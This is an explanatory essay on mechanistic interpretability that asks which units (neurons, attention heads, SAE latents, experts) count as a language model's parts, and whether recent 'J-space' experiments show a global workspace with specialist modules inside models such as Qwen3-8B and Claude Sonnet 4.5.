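Llama 3.1's arithmetic, for example, can be described in two compatible ways. We need to identify the 28 neurons that do the addition to explain where the model adds 6 to 8, and the circles those neurons write to if we want to explain how it stores the result.

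Pluralism would be too easy, though, if it excused every list. A small network shows where the limits are. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, which are each 0 or 1, and it should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. Its two neurons and its output are

$$n_1 = \text{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad n_2 = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad y = n_1 - 2n_2$$

and it answers yes when $y$ is above 0.5. Here are three accounts of what it does:

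- **Counting.** It counts the inputs that are on and answers yes if the count is one. The pair of neurons stores the count: (0, 0) for none, (1, 0) for one and (2, 1) for two.
- **Two conditions.** It works out whether at least one input is on, which it stores as $n_1 - n_2$, and whether both are on, which it stores as $n_2$. It answers yes if the first condition holds and the other doesn't.
- **Two separate cases.** It checks whether only $a$ is on and whether only $b$ is on, and answers yes in either case.

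The first two accounts pass a swapping test. If we replace the stored count with the count from another input, the network gives the answer for the new count. We can also change either condition separately. With both inputs off, for example, setting "at least one" to true while leaving "both" false gives the neurons values of 1 and 0, and the network answers yes, as the account predicts.

The account with two separate cases is wrong. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both produce the activations (1, 0), so the neurons cannot store which input was on. Several accounts of this network can be correct, but facts about its activations rule out others.

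### Do explanations have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues connect this question to statistics by proposing to treat an explanation as a quantity that researchers estimate from records of a network's computation. The quantity is identifiable if such records could, in principle, determine a single value for it. For instance, if we know only that two numbers add up to 10, we can't work out what the numbers are, however many times we check their sum. Méloux and colleagues argue that a lack of identifiability helps explain why interpretability research produces false discoveries and results that vary or fail to generalize.

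Earlier experiments by members of the same group tested this on networks small enough for an exhaustive search, and found more than one answer at every stage:

- Several circuits within a network could reproduce its behavior.
- One circuit could have several interpretations.
- Several algorithms could match the network under interventions.
- One algorithm could match several different subspaces.

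Some of these results are less troubling than others. Suppose we give the two-input network a second copy of both neurons and add the outputs. Either pair is then enough to produce the right answers, but it would be a mistake to call either one "the" mechanism, since the intact network uses both. Researchers can avoid this mistake by asking which parts contribute in the intact network as well as which parts would be enough alone.

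In other cases, the accounts conflict. If one predicts that a certain swap will change the answer and another predicts that it won't, at most one is right, and we can test which prediction holds by experiment. The experimenters considered requiring only that explanations predict a network's behavior or let us control it, in which case having several would be harmless. They also discussed stricter criteria for people who think understanding requires a unique explanation, and checking each explanation in several complementary ways.

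Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a more realist view. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. Their view is a useful check on pluralism because it implies that choosing a purpose doesn't make an explanation true. But a well-defined measure of fit can still give two explanations the same score, as it would for the first two accounts of the two-input network, so realism about explanations does not require a single list of units.

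The difficulty also affects theories of how training shapes a network. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts from the idea that circuits compete during training, somewhat as organisms do under natural selection. It concludes that the hard part is saying where one circuit ends and another begins, because the theory's predictions change with the definition. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 form one circuit and neurons 2 and 3 form another. If training weakens neuron 2, we could describe the same change in the weights as a loss for both circuits, or as a loss for one and accidental damage to the other.

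The essay tentatively proposes working backward and looking for parts that training selects together. We would then discover the boundaries by measurement, but the measurement can still depend on the choice of coordinates. Whether two individual weights rise and fall together can depend on how we orient the residual stream, since a rotation mixes the weights a neuron uses to read from it. A definition that passes the invariance test would have to track something like each neuron's whole weight vector instead of individual weights.

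## How many specialists does a language model contain under each choice of unit?

Unclear boundaries between circuits also make it hard to apply global workspace theory to a language model, because the theory requires several specialists and we need boundaries to count them. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in 1988, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop a version based on the brain's wiring. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes a brain with largely independent systems for tasks such as vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and without awareness. According to the theory, we become conscious of information when the brain selects it and broadcasts it to all these systems, so that any of them can use it.

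In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues turned the theory into four indicators that researchers can look for in AI systems. Butlin, Long, Derek Shiller and Dillon Plunkett give a slightly modified list in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of replies that the AI company Anthropic invited to its own study:

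- The system has several specialized subsystems, or modules, which run in parallel and can each do sophisticated computational work.
- The modules connect to a workspace of limited capacity, so only selected information gets in.
- The workspace sends its contents to all the modules.
- What enters the workspace next depends on what it already holds, which lets it coordinate the modules on complex tasks.

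All four conditions refer to modules, so we can't fully check any of them without deciding what the modules are.

In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini look for modules in language agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly and store text between calls. The modules are parts of the program outside the network, such as those that handle perception, memory and planning. An agent therefore has only a few specialists, however many neurons its language model has, and rotating the model's residual stream would not change the count.

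However, several of these modules may be the same network with different prompts. In *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, Tait, Rode and Bensemann (2026) propose six markers of a workspace. They count repeated calls to one model as separate processes only if the calls have distinct roles, with their own state, interfaces or effects. A planner that keeps its own record of goals might qualify, but two prompts that differ only in wording would not. They found at most partial evidence of a workspace in GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models by themselves, and stronger evidence once a model had tools and memory.

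### Counting one model

There are far more candidates inside the network. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, has 36 layers with 12,288 MLP neurons each, or 442,368 in total. The website *Neuron Persona Library* tested how pushing each of these neurons up and then down changed the model's answers, for a total of 884,736 cases. Counting the two signs of a neuron's activation separately, following Cammarata, gives the same total.

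Each layer of Qwen3-8B also has 32 attention heads. Groups of four heads share their keys and values, so each group could also be counted as one unit, giving eight per layer. For feature directions, we can use *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a collection of SAEs that covers the residual stream at all 36 layers of the model's base version.

| Unit in Qwen3-8B | Per layer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of heads with shared keys and values | 8 | 288 |
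| Attention heads | 32 | 1,152 |
| MLP neurons | 12,288 | 442,368 |
| MLP neurons, counting each sign | 24,576 | 884,736 |
| SAE latents | 65,536 | 2,359,296 |

Neurons and heads don't overlap, so we can add their counts to get 443,520 units, or 885,888 if each neuron counts twice. Adding the latents would make less sense, because they describe the same residual stream that the neurons and heads write to.

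The Qwen team chose 16 latents for each of the stream's 4,096 coordinates. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), which introduces another kind of SAE, uses the same ratio for layer 18 of this model. With 64 latents per coordinate, the model's total would be about 9.4 million.

For a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the total depends on which published dictionaries are counted. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on each of the model's 28 layers, or roughly 459,000 and 1.84 million latents in all. The *Qwen-Scope* SAEs for the base version have about 918,000 in all. He, Wang and colleagues also trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, and counting these would triple their totals. They found that, on attention outputs, the larger dictionary preserved the model's performance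 less reliably than the smaller one, and they suggest that it may have split stable features into finer but less consistent ones.

All these totals also include a feature once for each layer where it appears, so a Texas feature that lasts for 20 layers could add 20 latents.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the expert is another possible unit. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, or 6,144 in total, and each token is routed to eight experts per layer, or 384 in all. Each expert has 768 neurons, so the model has about 4.7 million neurons. The Qwen team trained two sets of SAEs for it, one with about 1.6 million latents in total and the other with about 6.3 million, so the model has fewer latents than neurons under the first set and more under the second.

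### Does the number matter?

The theory's first condition requires more than one specialist and sets no maximum, so 1,152 and 2.4 million would both meet it. A higher count isn't better evidence. For example, a computer that runs a face-recognition program and a translation program has two specialists, however many instructions each program contains.

The choice of unit matters more for broadcasting. Suppose a network has 100 circuits of ten neurons each, and a message reaches one neuron in every circuit. The message reaches every specialist if the specialists are circuits, but only 10% of them if they are neurons. Butlin and colleagues explain that in the traditional theory, the workspace doesn't have to affect every computation directly, as long as each one takes place inside a module that receives the information.

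Deciding whether any of these units qualifies as a specialist is harder than counting them. A specialist has to be specialized, work fairly independently of the others, and be able to read from the workspace and write to it. To check the last requirement, we need to know where the workspace is. If it is the residual stream, the obvious candidate, then every transformer would meet this requirement, even an untrained one, because every neuron and head reads from the stream and writes to it.

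### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a much smaller workspace in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for information that a model could put into words if asked, because neuroscientists often use verbal report as a sign of conscious access. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects what the model is likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, they compute

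$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompts}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a matrix that records how much each coordinate of the final stream changes when we slightly change each coordinate at layer $\ell$. The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over positions and 1,000 prompts. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one context and leaves the words that an activation generally makes more likely. To read an activation, they apply this matrix and then the model's usual last steps:

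$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is a ranked list of tokens. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for one token.

For example, suppose the stream has two coordinates and the final readout for "spider" is $(1, 2)$. Between some earlier layer and the end, the model keeps both coordinates and adds half of the first to the second. The J-lens vector for "spider" at that earlier layer is then $(2, 2)$, and leaving out normalization, the activation $(3, 1)$ scores 8. The logit lens, an older method that applies the final readout directly, would give a score of 5 because it leaves out what the later layers add to the second coordinate.

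Like the tokens' readout vectors, J-lens vectors turn with the stream. If we rotate it by $R$, the product $W_U J_\ell$ becomes

$$(W_U R^\top)(RJ_\ell R^\top) = (W_U J_\ell)R^\top$$

so every token's score stays the same.

The J-lens vectors aren't a basis, because there are too many of them. Qwen3-8B, for instance, would have about 150,000 in 4,096 dimensions, so there would be many ways to write the same activation as a combination of them. Gurnee and colleagues avoid this by allowing only a few at a time. They define the J-space as the set of all sums of positive multiples of at most $k$ J-lens vectors, with $k$ usually no more than 25. They call its contents privileged because the model uses them in special ways, which is a different sense of the word from the one in "privileged basis".

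### What the J-space holds

The choice of 25 comes from measuring how many J-lens vectors are active at once. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from more and more J-lens vectors until adding another helped less than adding a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened around 25 vectors. At that point, the J-lens vectors explained at most 10% more of the variance than the same number of random directions.

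Several J-lens vectors can describe one idea, though. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read appeared in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any layer. When all the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including words the model had not reached yet. Dehaene and Naccache note that 25 items would be high for human working memory, which most estimates put at three or four, but they think the J-space may hold something closer to one state of mind than to dozens of separate thoughts. Counting the contents of the workspace therefore raises the same problem as counting specialists.

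The researchers also tested whether the model uses these contents. They gave it the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, leaving everything perpendicular to both unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Because one swap changed all four answers, the four kinds of question can't each use a separate copy of the country.

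In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues divided each concept's direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. When they used it to replace one concept with another, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they used the outside part, scaled to the same strength.

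Much of what the model does doesn't seem to need the J-space. After the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" there, the model named French as the language of a Spanish passage but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When they removed the strongest J-space contents across a wide range of layers, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions that required several reasoning steps fell to near zero.

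### Who reads the workspace?

A workspace also needs readers. To measure how strongly the next MLP layer responds to a direction $v$ of length 1, Gurnee and colleagues compute its gain:

$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v)\rVert}{\text{median over random } u \text{ of } \lVert \text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(u)\rVert}$$

A gain of 1 means that the layer responds no more strongly than to a random direction. For J-lens vectors, the median gain was near 1 in the early layers, rose to roughly 10 in the middle layers and fell again near the end. For the vectors that neurons in the preceding layer write to the residual stream, the median gain stayed near 1 throughout. Neurons' axes may be special inside an MLP layer, but the next MLP layer responds to a typical neuron's output about as strongly as to a random direction.

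Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is approximate, because the stream never carries just one direction and an MLP layer's response depends on what else the stream carries. The comparison also somewhat favors J-lens vectors because, as Butlin and colleagues point out, a method that selects directions for their effect on future output should be expected to find ones with large effects inside the model.

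Attention heads can also spread the J-space's contents. If a head reads a vector $v$, it writes $W_{OV}v$, where $W_{OV}$ combines its value and output matrices. The researchers scored heads on two measures:

- Gain measures how long $W_{OV}v$ is, compared with the result for random directions.
- Label preservation measures whether $W_{OV}v$ is closer to $v$ than to the other vectors in the set. A head that turned "dog" into "cat" could have a high gain but would do badly here.

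They then ranked each head by whichever of the two measures it did worse on, took the top 1% of heads in the middle layers, and called these broadcast heads. Picking the best of many heads always produces some high scores, so they repeated the selection for other sets of directions, including neurons' output vectors and a randomly rotated copy of the J-lens vectors. The rotation changes only how the vectors line up with the heads' weights, and few tests of neurons include a control this good. The heads they selected for the real J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than those they selected for either of these alternatives.

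They also switched off the broadcast heads. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 J-lens tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when they switched off the same number of random heads. The model's top prediction for the next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. In another test, they added a concept to the J-space and asked the model whether it had noticed an injected thought. Switching off the broadcast heads reduced how often it named the right concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads caused no drop.

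According to Anthropic, in some parts of the network about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests in another invited commentary why training might produce such shared directions. If many circuits write a concept such as "basketball" and many others read it, they must all use the same direction, although it doesn't matter which one. A group of units could therefore share a workspace without any unit being dedicated to it.

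### Do the units qualify as specialists?

Neurons easily meet some of the requirements for a module. Those in the same layer work in parallel and independently, and most may also be specialized, if Cammarata's audits are right. But a single neuron's computation is less sophisticated than Butlin and colleagues expect from a module.

The *Neuron Persona Library* asked Qwen3-8B "Who are you?" while pushing one neuron at a time. In 34,220 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. However, the strongest pushes added a vector 1.25 times as long as the typical residual-stream vector. Such large changes don't show what a neuron normally does, and equally strong pushes along random directions might also produce strange answers.

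Many neurons are also too early in the model to read the J-space directly. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space behaves like a workspace only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Information moves forward through the layers, and attention can retrieve only what earlier layers have computed, so a neuron in the first third of the model can read the workspace only through words the model has already written. A neuron in the last few layers can read the workspace but writes too late to change it. A workspace at the same relative depth in Qwen3-8B would cover about 19 layers, which contain about 233,000 of the model's 442,368 neurons and 608 of its 1,152 attention heads.

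Attention heads do more than individual neurons, since each one compares positions and selects what to copy. They also run in parallel within a layer, though VPD found computations that span several heads. The broadcast heads carry the workspace's contents to other positions, so they seem to be part of the workspace's wiring rather than specialists that use it.

SAE latents in the residual stream may be closer to possible messages than to specialists. Some neurons and heads write a feature direction for France and others read it, but the direction itself does not take in information and work on it. If that is right, the 2.4 million latents should not be counted. The pieces that VPD finds in the weights do take in information, but they do even less work than neurons because they contain no nonlinearity.

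By design, experts look most like modules. Each has hundreds of neurons, reads the residual stream, works in parallel with the other chosen experts and writes its result back. Engineers also gave them clear boundaries, which rotating the stream does not change. It is less clear whether they specialize in recognizable tasks, since inneratom-ai found that routers in some models sort tokens largely by which word they are. Routing also works against global broadcasting. When Qwen3-30B-A3B's router picks eight experts for a token, the other 120 in that layer receive nothing from that token, regardless of what the workspace contains.

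None of these units is a good match for a module in the brain, such as the visual system. Small units are easy to separate but each does too little, and larger units are harder to separate. A group of neurons might be a better match, such as the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Are there any modules?

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has many of the functions of a global workspace but only some of its structure. They write that a transformer has no obviously separable input processors, and that they provide no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules with specific functions.

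Their best evidence of competition also concerns contents rather than modules. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38% of the way through the model, it switched sharply from one country to the other. This switch could happen whether the candidates came from two modules or from one tangled network. They have not identified the mechanism that determines what enters the J-space.

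Dehaene and Naccache are more willing to see the brain's organization in the model. They write that the model's architecture does not initially separate encapsulated modules from a workspace, but that this separation appears with training. Judging by what Gurnee and colleagues say about their own evidence, the experiments support the emergence of a workspace better than the emergence of modules.

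Dehaene and Naccache also describe an important difference between the J-space and the brain. Their theory predicts workspace neurons with long fibers that connect distant areas, which are especially common in regions such as the prefrontal cortex. The J-space is a set of directions across ordinary units that also carry information outside the workspace, rather than a dedicated population of units. They think the brain's physical constraints probably favored dedicated cells, and that computers have different constraints. They consider such details largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously, because they define conscious processing by what it does, which is to select information and make it available throughout the system.

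If we accept this argument, the workspace doesn't need a privileged basis. A set of directions can serve as the workspace even if no neuron or coordinate belongs to it. But the argument is about how a machine implements its workspace, so the machine still needs specialists that share it.

Butlin and colleagues are more doubtful, and separate three claims of increasing strength. The first is that some language models have a set of representations available for report and reasoning, and they find strong support for it. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. They see signs of this, but no conclusive evidence. The third is that this stream is a workspace of the kind the theory describes, which integrates modules and broadcasts to all of them. They note that a language model may instead consist of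 many circuits that vary widely in sophistication and in how closely they work together, in which case it would be unclear what broadcasting to every module means.

They consider even the broadcast heads inconclusive evidence, because the scores are averages. A head could score well by copying part of the J-space accurately and ignoring the rest, or by copying all of it imperfectly. They would be more convinced by heads that copied most of the J-space accurately.

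Butlin and colleagues don't object to calling the J-space a global workspace. They also warn that the modular picture of the human brain is contested and probably idealized, so a language model without clear modules may differ more from the theory than from actual human brains.

In a commentary, Nanda reports replicating the core results on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and considers the evidence overwhelming that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory. But Nanda is not convinced of all the finer claims about the J-space's structure, which include the gain and broadcast-head measurements, and takes no strong position on whether the J-space resembles a global workspace.

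Researchers could look for modules more directly by testing groups of units such as the 28 addition neurons. If the group is a specialist, switching it off should impair addition in many kinds of question but leave grammar and factual recall largely intact. Placing a different number in the J-space should change what the group adds, and the group's answer should appear there, where other parts of the model can use it. If the 28 neurons passed these tests, they would count as one specialist.
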